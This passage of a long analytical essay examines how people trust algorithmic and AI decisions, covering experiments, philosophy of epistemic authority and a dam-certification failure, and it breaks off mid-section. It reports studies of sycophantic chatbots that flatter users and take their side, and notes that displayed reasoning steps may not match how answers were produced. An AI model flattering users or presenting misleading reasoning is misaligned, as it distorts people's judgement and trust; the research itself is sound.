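People may prefer a machine beforehand and still dislike its decisions. In an online experiment by the economists Chugunova and Luhan, described in Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, pairs of people earned money from a series of tasks and a third party then redistributed it between them. More than 200 participants in the UK and Germany voted on whether a human or an algorithm should decide, and over 60% chose the algorithm. The margin of error for a sample that size is about seven percentage points, so the majority is fairly secure but not large.

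Participants favoured the algorithm whether or not discrimination was possible, so a wish to avoid a biased human doesn't seem to explain their preference. After seeing the decisions, they were less satisfied with the algorithm's than with the human's and thought them less fair. Their ratings depended mostly on how much money they got and on their own idea of a fair split. They tolerated decisions that departed from this idea if they could see a principle behind them, but reacted very badly to splits that fitted no principle. Luhan thinks more consistent algorithms would win more support, so the low ratings may reflect what this algorithm did rather than a general dislike of being judged by one.

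*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people that showed a different pattern. Participants considered a decision against them fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when an AI had made it. The researchers attribute this to the belief that AI is unemotional. Reminding people that AI can be biased narrowed the difference.

These results are hard to reconcile with Chugunova and Luhan's, and other results are in dispute too. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) cites earlier work in which adults thought AI-supported decisions less fair, particularly when the outcome was bad for them. The kind of decision may matter, because an applicant can blame a rejection on a recruiter's dislike, while anyone can compare a split of earned money with a principle. No experiment here tested that explanation directly. If the six experiments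 are right, an organisation that has a machine deliver bad news will get fewer complaints, even when the news is wrong.

People also change their opinion of machines without learning anything new about them. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, the political scientist Florian Stoeckel and his colleagues asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if an AI decided, and how likely if human recruiters did. Half of the respondents answered the question about AI first, and the other half answered the question about humans first.

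Respondents who had just thought about biased recruiters were more favourable to the AI, and those who had started with the AI became more critical of the recruiters. The survey described no actual system, so respondents could not have been reacting to evidence that one was fair. Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept an AI system could talk about human failings instead of showing that the system works. Pointing to human failings is sometimes a sound argument, since a machine only has to do better than the people it replaces, but showing that it does requires measuring both.

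### Appreciation, aversion and automation bias

Psychologists use several terms for the ways people respond to automated advice. *Algorithm appreciation*, which Logg, Minson and Moore named in 2019, is a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's. *Algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is the tendency to give up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still better than the alternative. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

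A driver shows algorithm appreciation if she trusts a navigation app's estimate of a journey time over her brother's without having tested either. If the app then sends her into a traffic jam and she goes back to asking her brother, who is wrong more often, she shows algorithm aversion. If she follows the app past a "road closed" sign, she shows automation bias. She could do all three in the same month without being inconsistent, because appreciation comes from her expectations before she has any experience, aversion from a failure she has seen, and automation bias from not stopping to consider other evidence. Appreciation needn't be a mistake, since the app may well be the better guide.

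The type of task strongly affects which adviser people prefer. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* recounts a 2019 finding by Castelo and colleagues that people expect AI to do well at objective tasks and badly at subjective ones. It also cites 2020 work by Longoni and Cian, in which people were sceptical of AI recommendations when choosing for pleasure rather than usefulness.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found the same division among 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. They gave the students thirty everyday questions and asked whom they would consult: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI chatbots 28%. They mostly chose chatbots for factual questions, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones, such as what to do about a wish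 for revenge.

The students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to pick the AI, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust". Fifty-five students from one university are too few to establish this, especially as the researchers fitted separate statistical models for many combinations of question and adviser, so some patterns will appear by chance. But the idea is consistent with Stoeckel's much larger survey. In both studies, doubts about other people seem to lead people to favour the machine.

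A risk score, such as the hospital software's percentile, looks like the answer to a factual question. People who prefer machines for facts and humans for moral questions would therefore tend to accept the score, even though its designers made moral choices. The experiments make this plausible, but none tested whether participants would classify a value judgement expressed as a number as factual or moral.

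Algorithm aversion could protect people from bad scores, but only if users see the mistakes. A driver whose app leads them into a traffic jam knows immediately that it was wrong. A doctor who receives a low risk score for a sick patient may never learn that the patient missed a place on a programme as a result. Users may therefore choose a system with hidden errors over a better one whose errors they can see.

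Automation bias is harder to observe outside a laboratory, because someone who agrees with a machine may have good reasons. The doctors in the Obermeyer study corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. They may have followed the algorithm without thinking, or they may have lacked the time or information to do better. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to present a wrong recommendation alongside evidence that it is wrong, and compare people who see both with people who see only the evidence.

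### Wrong answers that read well

Many people now consult language models in private, without a colleague to question the answer. An early experiment tested how well people judge a model's answers to medical questions. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had a language model answer the same questions. Four practising physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

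The researchers ran three experiments with 100 people each, using 30 answers from doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate ones. In the first, 98 participants who passed the screening guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the accurate AI answers and 50% for the less accurate ones, about the same as random guessing. Their confidence was still close to 4 on a five-point scale, and it was no lower when they were wrong.

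In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing where they came from. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the less accurate advice, which the researchers considered potentially harmful.

When participants saw a source label, they trusted the accurate AI answers more if it said a doctor had written them. This counts against the idea that the word "AI" gives an answer special authority. People trusted clear, confident text, and trusted it more when it seemed to come from a qualified person.

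The comparison reflects less badly on participants than the paper's title suggests. An answer that one physician endorsed and three marked "maybe" counted as low accuracy, so some answers in that group were only doubtful. The doctors had typed short replies for a web forum, some with spelling mistakes, and participants found the AI's tidier answers slightly easier to understand (about 4.5 out of 5, against 4.3). The 44% figure comes from an early model's answers to one set of questions and can't be applied to current chatbots. But greater accuracy doesn't make a model's remaining errors easier for a patient to spot.

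Many chatbots now display a series of reasoning steps, often called a chain of thought, before the answer, and this may also invite trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that these steps look like a person working through a problem and so make it easier to treat the system as an expert. The paper cites studies showing that the displayed steps don't always match the process that produced the answer. Users may see only a summary of the steps written by a smaller model, or a status label such as "analysing".

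Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say that the steps need not increase deference. In their account, human-like reasoning lets people see the system as an adviser, and people follow it because they believe it knows more than they do. They cite work in which an explanation increased trust even when its content was random. They also report that fewer than 1% of people click the links in Google's AI summaries to check them against the sources. This is weaker evidence, because someone who wants to know a film's running time has little reason to click.

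### Agreement that passes for objectivity

A chatbot can also win trust by telling people they are right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people.

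Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) described two of these experiments in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the average ratings from people who got the agreeing system, relative to those from people who got the disagreeing one.

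| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the system's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In their written comments, some participants described the agreeing chatbot, which was instructed to take the user's side, as "objective", "fair" or giving an "honest assessment". Such comments were about as common for the disagreeing chatbot, which was instructed to do the opposite. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so an impression of objectivity was almost no evidence of whether a chatbot was taking the user's side.

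However, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the comparison system to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares a supportive system with a critical one, neither of them objective, and some of the difference between their effects must come from the critical system making people doubt themselves. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who became more certain was not necessarily more wrong. The imagined disputes are better on this point because other people had already judged them.

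The experiment with imagined disputes also varied the tone, with half of the responses sounding like a close friend and half more like a machine. Tone made no difference to how right people thought they were, but it did affect their trust in the system's honesty and good intentions. The published estimates imply that agreement raised this trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the response sounded like a machine, and hardly at all when it sounded like a friend. People may recognise flattery more easily when it comes in a friendly voice. The difference between the two tones was only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

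If people mistake agreement for objectivity, a warning might help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about conflicts in their own lives. Each person saw one of four screens, assigned at random. The first had no label, and the second had a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The banner on the third warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

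The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any of the measures, although recent legislative proposals in the United States have concentrated on this kind of disclosure. Both stronger warnings lowered perceived objectivity and trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 each, and lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 and 0.16. But they did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 with one warning and 0.09 with the other, and both intervals included zero. Their willingness to repair the relationship barely changed.

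This doesn't prove that the warnings had no influence. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a reduction of 0.15 would matter, and the intervals for belief in being right extend past that, to 0.19 and 0.20. A fall of 0.09 is almost as large as the fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity, though only the second reached significance. The title draws a sharper contrast between perception and influence than the numbers support.

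Comparing the warnings' effects with the increases they were meant to undo better supports the contrast. By a rough calculation from the intervals in the earlier live-chat experiment, the agreeing chatbot had raised participants' trust in its competence by about 0.3 standard deviations and their belief that they were right by about 0.6. So the warnings removed about a third of the extra trust and about a seventh of the extra certainty. Even the largest reduction in certainty within the interval, 0.20, would leave two-thirds of the increase.

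Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge a chatbot deliberately but that it influences them through a different process. Their warnings did not reduce participants' sense that the chatbot understood and validated them. The paper also cites evidence that flattery from other people still affects those who know it is insincere, and that people readily accept that others are biased while exempting themselves. Researchers and pollsters who only ask people how objective a system seems can therefore miss much of its effect on them.

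### Certificates that changed almost nothing

Studies of certificates also need to distinguish what people say from what they do. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured both with 520 people in Germany. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand to a financial adviser at an online bank. For three of the four groups, the adviser was software called FinBot, and those three groups differed in what they were told about how it had been checked.

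One group received no information about checks. Another read that TÜV, a German inspection organisation well known for testing cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot had undergone formal verification, a mathematical proof about how a program behaves. The remaining group had a human adviser with a professional certificate.

| Adviser | People | Trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment | Felt understanding (1–5) |
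|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.25 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a significant effect on trust in FinBot or on the sum invested. For both measures, the differences between the three FinBot groups accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. The standard deviations imply that neither form of assurance is likely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points. The result for money is less precise, because people varied so much in what they invested that the proof could have reduced the average by about €3,000 or increased it by about €12,000.

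The human adviser received the most money on average, which counts somewhat against the idea that people prefer machines because they are impersonal. But the preference was small. Based on the reported averages, the human received about 0.18 standard deviations more than the average for the three FinBot groups together, somewhat less than the 0.27 that Tausch and colleagues report.

The certificate and the proof affected how well people felt they understood the adviser. The rating rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.30 with the proof, and the information accounted for 3.8% of the variation. Participants had read that somebody checked the software, which told them little about how it picks investments. Overestimating one's understanding could do harm in other settings, but here it didn't lead people to hand over noticeably more money.

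The certificate may have had so little effect partly because participants read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Real seals seldom come with such a statement, so the experiment shows how people respond to a certificate when they have just read its limits, not how they respond to a logo on a web page. Participants also had no experience of such a certificate, because TÜV's AI laboratory was not yet certifying AI systems at the time.

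The proof had more generous wording, with "formal guarantees" of correct functioning, and still won no extra trust. A test can only try some of the inputs a program might meet, whereas a proof covers all of them. Tausch and colleagues give an example of a property that someone might prove about a robo-adviser, which in simplified form is

for every client x: if x is averse to risk, then f(x) is a low-risk portfolio,

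where f(x) is the portfolio that the program recommends. This is valuable to a cautious client. But it doesn't imply that the portfolio will make money, and a client who mainly wants to know about returns could reasonably ignore it, because returns are outside the scope of the proof. So the lack of an effect isn't a clear case of people undervaluing good evidence.

People gave almost no weight to a claim about every possible client, but responded much more strongly to results. In the last part of the experiment, half of the participants learnt that their investment had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This substantially changed their ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness and dependability. One five-year result is fairly weak evidence of an adviser's skill, since a good adviser can lose money in a bad market, and the participants had read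 that market conditions contributed to the result.

### Mixed results for seals and labels

Other experiments with seals, several of which Tausch and colleagues review, have produced conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found in 2008 that labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the labels meant. Wischnewski and colleagues found no effect of AI certification labels in 2024. But a 2016 study of online shops, by a different team also led by a Kim, found that web assurance seals, which state that an outside body has checked a site's business or security practices, increased trust and reduced customers' worries.

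One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", which Adam and colleagues introduced in 2020. The idea is that a label helps only until people trust a product enough without it. A seal would then influence a nervous customer on an unknown website but not a customer of a familiar shop. This fits some of the results but does not obviously fit FinBot. Participants without any information rated their trust at 3.16 out of 5 and invested about half of their money, so both had plenty of room to rise. For the explanation to hold there, the tipping point would have to lie below the middle of the scale.

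People also rate certificates as more important than their behaviour suggests. In survey data that Todd and Seay analysed in 2020, around 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called professional designations or certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. But when Tausch and colleagues showed people a certificate without asking whether it mattered, it made little difference. People asked directly about certificates probably feel that a sensible investor ought to care about them.

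Seals can mislead people even where they don't raise general trust. In 1999 Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal that covered a shop's business and security practices. Consumers who saw it expected better products, although the seal did not cover product quality. Later work that Tausch and colleagues cite also found that users relied too heavily on web seals and misread them. This credibility is unearned even if the certifier checked exactly what it claimed to check, because people extend the result to something else. Researchers who ask only how much people trust a shop would miss this mistake.

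These findings only weakly support the claim that certificates create trust. Some seals have raised trust among online shoppers, but the AI certificates in these experiments did not. People may misread what a seal covers more often than they trust it too much overall, but the evidence for this comes largely from early online shopping and may not apply to people who have since seen thousands of seals.

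### Courts and purchasers

Experiments with lay participants also leave out much of what certificates do. Each participant in the FinBot experiment saw one adviser and decided how much to invest. A purchasing manager usually compares several products, and one of them may lack a certificate that all the others have. The manager might choose based on the certificate even if it would not increase anyone's trust in a product seen alone. Researchers could test this by showing the same buyers two similar products and switching which one has the certificate.

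Purchasers also often have to justify their choices, whereas nobody in the FinBot experiment had to explain to a superior why they had entrusted money to uncertified software. A hospital manager who answers to a superior may choose the certified product because it will be easier to defend if something goes wrong, whatever she thinks of the certifier. Porter's engineers used cost-benefit analysis for much the same reason. Sometimes the employer's rules or its insurer exclude uncertified products, in which case the manager's purchase is not evidence of trust.

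Judges and juries differ from the volunteers in other ways. They hear opposing lawyers and witnesses, and they may have days to think about a machine's output instead of a few minutes. Cross-examination might expose a weak certificate quickly. But a judge may also have to treat compliance with a recognised standard as legally relevant, and case records are better evidence than psychology of how far courts do that with audit standards. The surgeons who worried about X-rays a century ago feared juries in particular, but none of the experiments here showed a machine's judgement to a mock jury.

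Neither the FinBot experiment nor the seal studies that Tausch and colleagues describe measured whether a certificate makes people check less, which is the question closest to automation bias. Two buyers with the same moderate trust in a certificate would answer a questionnaire about trust the same way, but one may cancel her own inspection because of the certificate while the other still inspects. Researchers could measure checking directly by giving procurement officers products with known faults, certifying some of the products at random, and counting how many faults each officer finds. They could also tell half of the officers that they will have to explain their decisions, to see whether accountability makes them look harder.

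## When deferring to a machine is justified

Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, disagree about when people should trust a machine. Experiments can't settle this, because they only show how far people do trust one. Suppose a hospital's software reads X-rays more accurately than its doctors do. Some philosophers think that is reason enough for a doctor to believe its verdicts. Others think she also needs someone who takes responsibility for the software's mistakes, as a colleague would for a second opinion.

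### Authority without beliefs

People often defer to doctors, lawyers and accountants without following their reasoning. These professionals are epistemic authorities, sources that know a domain so much better than we do that we have reason to defer to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) treats authority as relative to the person who defers, whereas an expert has to know the domain better than most of the community. A second-year medical student who is not an expert can still be an authority for her grandfather on what his pills do.

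*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out a common argument that language models cannot be authorities, because an authority must know or understand much more than a novice, knowledge requires beliefs, and language models have no beliefs. The philosopher Rico Hauswald saw three possible responses: accept the conclusion, credit the models with beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He chose the third because people's relationships with language models resemble novices' relationships with experts in several ways. On his account, someone who defers to a language model treats its outputs as signs of the truth, strong enough to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably connected to what is true.

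In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. They want trust to rest on demonstrated competence, on claims that others can test and refute, and on good intellectual conduct. They work at Google, which sells such systems, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

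This reliability view explains why people are right to believe a thermometer, which has no beliefs either. It also fits the likelihood ratio, which can be calculated without knowing what goes on in an inspector's mind. But Hauswald's definition does not show how a user could tell whether a system meets it. A chatbot answers questions about tax, medicine and medieval history in the same fluent prose, but may be reliable about only one of them.

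### Should a verdict replace your own reasons?

In the classic theory of epistemic authority, Linda Zagzebski holds that people should replace their own evidence with an authority's testimony, not add the testimony to it. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this preemption thesis to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Lange calls the version for machines "AI preemptionism".

The main argument for deferring to a machine is that it has a better track record. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of X-rays and a doctor about 85%, the question is always whether a bone is broken, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 18.5% of the X-rays, and the tool will be right in about 77% of those disagreements. A doctor who always defers will be right 95% of the time. If she instead sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right only 90% of the time.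 Overruling the tool therefore lowers her accuracy unless she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. Authorities sometimes overlook a reason that a novice has, and users of a machine with an impressive record may defer uncritically because they assume it has already taken their reason into account. Preemption can also entrench people in communities with bad authorities, because followers who have given up their own reasons have little left to judge the leader by. Lange thinks this is harder to notice when software also selects what people see. Human experts show signs of failure, such as hesitation or a breach of their profession's methods, and he thinks AI systems lack these signs. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output also ends up with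 no reasoning at all.

These objections do not apply equally to every system. An X-ray tool doesn't choose what its user reads, so entrenchment is mainly a worry about news feeds and chatbots. The absence of signs of failure is a more general problem, as Shekar's experiments with medical answers suggest, but developers can partly fix it by having a tool print a well-tested probability with each verdict. Lange is also too generous to machines when he suggests that they work free of social and economic pressures, because the companies that build and deploy them are subject to those pressures.

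He proposes a total evidence view, on which a machine's verdict is one reason among others. Users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
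- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

If deference is the default, this view is closer to preemption than it sounds. Some preemptionists already accept that evidence against a source's credibility defeats its authority, and the first three circumstances arguably supply such evidence. The remaining dispute is about the user's own independent reason.

Lange expects the total evidence view to keep professionals' skills in use, because they must keep looking for grounds to withhold deference. The view also supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, since people can catch what the machine missed. That argument depends on people being able to catch errors, which the doctors in the Obermeyer study mostly failed to do. Lange thinks few current systems deserve this default deference. Narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have had rigorous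 clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

### Understanding and indifference to truth

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding, along with abilities that AI systems don't show, so high accuracy doesn't make a machine an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities. In their view, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds that AI alone can hold only weak authority, in certain contexts.

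Understanding matters when circumstances change. A radiologist who knows why a fracture shows up as a dark line can allow for a badly positioned foot, while a tool trained on well-positioned feet may fail without warning. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) similarly distinguishes transmitting truths reliably from understanding why they are true, and credits language models with only something like the first. However, a patient who just wants to know whether a bone is broken can learn this from a reliable source that understands nothing. Ferrario and colleagues give good reasons not to call the tool an expert, but these are not reasons to ignore its verdict. Their hybrid also requires the doctor to make the tool part of her thinking "successfully", and a doctor who copies the verdict from the screen has hardly done that.

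Mizrahi objects that language models may be "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. If the models' outputs are bullshit in this sense, Mizrahi argues, the models deserve no epistemic respect. The title of Hauswald's reply, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is a question about why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

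A machine that is indifferent to truth can still be reliable, as a thermometer is. A human bullshitter is a poor source because nothing ties what he says to the facts, but training can tie a machine's outputs to the facts whether or not the machine cares about them. Training doesn't always do this, as sycophantic chatbots show. Indifference to truth is therefore a reason to demand a track record before deferring to a machine, but it doesn't justify ignoring a good one. In *Output first*, Wyatt likewise proposes judging language models by the quality of their output.

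Mizrahi also argues that if language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, they can't be epistemic authorities, however often they are right.

### Trust, reliance and opaque instruments

The most developed argument for requiring responsibility is about science. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, builds it on what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of science accept. It runs as follows:

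1. Modern research is collaborative, and scientists often lack the expertise to check what their colleagues contribute.
2. They therefore have to trust their colleagues, which is more than relying on them. Someone who relies on a rope may be disappointed, but only an agent can betray trust, for example by faking data or making reckless choices about risk.
3. Only agents who can take responsibility for what they do are suitable objects of this trust.
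4. Instruments have so far fitted into this arrangement. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its makers, who do understand it and can answer for it.
5. Many AI systems are "essentially" opaque. Their computations are too fast and complex for any human being to follow, including the developers.
6. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for how such a system reaches its results, so scientists depend on something that they can neither check nor trust.

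Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. The patch made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error.

The reliabilists Durán and Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if validation, robustness checks and past performance show that its results are reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes actual practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. She sees no problem with scientists using AI to suggest hypotheses that they then justify by other means.

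In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues against the claim that opacity rules out trust. Human minds are opaque too, so if the claim were true, nobody could trust a scientist. His example is a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports her conclusion by pointing to plaques in the scan, her training and her past accuracy, although she can't be sure how her mind reached it. Developers can offer similar support for a classifier's verdict by using software that highlights the features behind it. They can then test the explanation, for instance by masking those features to see whether performance drops.

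Koskinen responds to the comparison with minds by arguing that scientists publish a justification that others can examine and judge regardless of how the idea arose. An after-the-fact model of what a classifier did may not provide such a justification. Peters concedes that after-the-fact explanations can mislead. Besides accuracy, he asks that developers monitor their systems, work with scientists and test the explanations in several ways. He would then allow for degrees of trust and responsibility.

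Peters has the stronger argument about "full" responsibility, since human scientists don't meet that standard either. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that physicists also managed with simulations that were inscrutable in practice. But Koskinen's worry about value choices still holds. A classifier can treat one kind of error as more acceptable than another even if nobody decided that it should, and developers can correct only the patterns they think to look for.

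The microscope comparison raises the question of whether AI systems are instruments at all. The philosopher Eloïse Boisseau thinks people are wrong to describe them as experts. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she criticises those who present such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses". She argued against the analogy with human experts in a 2026 paper. Majszak and Sartori replied in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

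Žliobaitė (2025) describes AI methods as "learned measurement instruments", which get from data to a quantity by a rule found in other data. Laboratories can calibrate them like any other instrument. But while a physicist can explain why mercury rises in a thermometer, nobody can derive the right reading from physics when a learned instrument contradicts a specialist, so the situation starts to look like a disagreement between two experts. Majszak and Sartori's reply allows for machine authority, but it does not by itself supply the responsible person whom Koskinen and Mizrahi find missing.

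### A clear X-ray and a patient who cannot stand

In a hypothetical case, a tool examines an X-ray of an injured ankle and reports no fracture. In the past, 95% of the patients it cleared had no fracture. But the clinician has just watched this patient try to stand and fail, and the tool receives only the image.

Suppose that, among patients the tool clears, those with a missed fracture are ten times as likely to be unable to stand as those without one. If a cleared patient cannot stand, the odds of a fracture rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. The tool is still more likely to be right than wrong, but a one-in-three chance of a broken ankle is far too high to send the patient home without a more detailed scan.

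A strict preemptionist would have the clinician set aside what she saw and believe that the ankle is sound. The track-record argument doesn't really support this. The 95% is an average over everyone the tool cleared, and the tool is right about only 66% of the cleared patients who can't stand. A more flexible preemptionist could say that the tool is no authority on such patients, but would then be giving much the same advice as Lange.

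For Lange, the failed attempt to stand is an independent reason that the tool's assessment did not include. The clinician should rerun the tool with this fact, if it accepts it as an input, or weigh the fact against the verdict herself. He doesn't say how much weight to give it, which matters a good deal. If patients with a missed fracture are only twice as likely to be unable to stand as patients without one, the probability of a fracture is under 10%. Often nobody has measured this difference, so the clinician has to guess.

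Hauswald's definition leads to the same conclusion if the clinician asks how reliable the output is for patients like this one. On Ferrario and colleagues' view, the expert is the clinician working with the tool, so a conclusion that ignores what either contributes isn't an expert one. If Mizrahi's argument about responsibility is extended from language models to this tool, the tool would have no authority and the decision would remain with the clinician. She could still use its output as evidence, since *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that people can rely even on human experts without believing them on their authority. Koskinen writes about research rather than clinics, but a scan that a radiologist can read and explain would provide the kind of public justification she asks for.

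So on almost every view, the patient should get a scan. The views disagree when the clinician has seen nothing new and merely feels that the tool is wrong. Lange and the preemptionists would then have her defer, and the earlier arithmetic supports them unless she has evidence that her feelings pick out the tool's mistakes. Those who make responsibility a condition of authority can't treat the tool's record as decisive, even at 99%. As advice about what to believe, this is hard to accept, because a clinician who follows her feelings over a tool with a much better record will misjudge more ankles.

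### Believing a verdict and imposing it

The case for responsibility is much stronger when someone uses a verdict against another person. Suppose an insurer adopts the same tool and refuses to pay for a further scan whenever it clears an ankle. Without other information, the insurer is justified in being 95% confident that a given patient has no fracture, but about 50 of every 1,000 patients it refuses will have one. The tool's accuracy doesn't give them a reason for the refusal, or someone to tell if they still can't stand on the ankle. A better tool might reduce the 50 to 10, but the insurer would still owe those 10 an explanation and a chance to object.

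Holding a decision-maker accountable doesn't give people reason to believe her verdicts if she isn't accurate. An official who decided injury claims by tossing a coin could sign every letter, hear every appeal and lose her job over her decisions, but they would still be worthless as evidence about the claimants' ankles. Whether people have reason to believe a verdict is a separate question from whether an institution may impose it, and what happens to people who dispute an imposed verdict depends mostly on the second question.

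Lange distinguishes his accuracy-based case for human oversight from moral arguments about accountability and autonomy. If machines improved until human reviewers never caught an error, his case would fail, but the moral arguments would still apply. Koskinen also separates the epistemic question from the moral one. In a reply that Peters quotes, she holds developers morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for tools whose workings they can't vouch for. An insurer or a developer could not use her argument to claim that a system was too opaque for anyone to be responsible for it.

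*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is persuasive for actions that affect others, but too strong for belief. If a hiker finds an abandoned weather station and its temperature readings match her own thermometer every day for a month, she has good reason to believe them, even though nobody is responsible for the station any more.

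Unlike the hiker, who did her own checking, the clinician got the 95% figure from a published study, the manufacturer, or a testing body that the manufacturer paid. Even if reliability is enough to justify deferring to a machine, she learns that the machine is reliable from people who could have been careless or dishonest, and she has to decide whether to trust them in Koskinen's full sense.

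## Why certifiers pass what they should fail

A certifier may pass something unsafe because it is dishonest or careless, because the owner misled it, or because the standard it applied allows too much. One of the best-documented cases is the collapse of a mining dam near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, on 25 January 2019. It killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. The dam belonged to the iron-ore company Vale, and the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable four months before the collapse. Courts in Brazil and Germany are still deciding who is responsible.

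### What the declaration permitted

The owner of a mining dam in Brazil must send the National Mining Agency a stability declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year. Without one, the owner must stop operating the dam, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). A refusal would therefore have been expensive for Vale. The people suing TÜV SÜD argue that it would also have led to evacuations and public warnings. When the dam failed, the mud crushed a Vale dining hall, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022).

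The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine extracts the ore. Between 1976 and 2013 contractors built it in stages to a height of 86 metres. They used the "upstream" method, in which each new bank stands on waste deposited behind the previous one. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that upstream dams are considered the most dangerous type of tailings dam, and that Chile, Peru and other earthquake-prone countries have banned them. Vale stopped adding waste in July 2016, but much of the existing waste stayed waterlogged.

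### How much margin is 1.09?

Engineers describe how close a slope is to sliding with a factor of safety:

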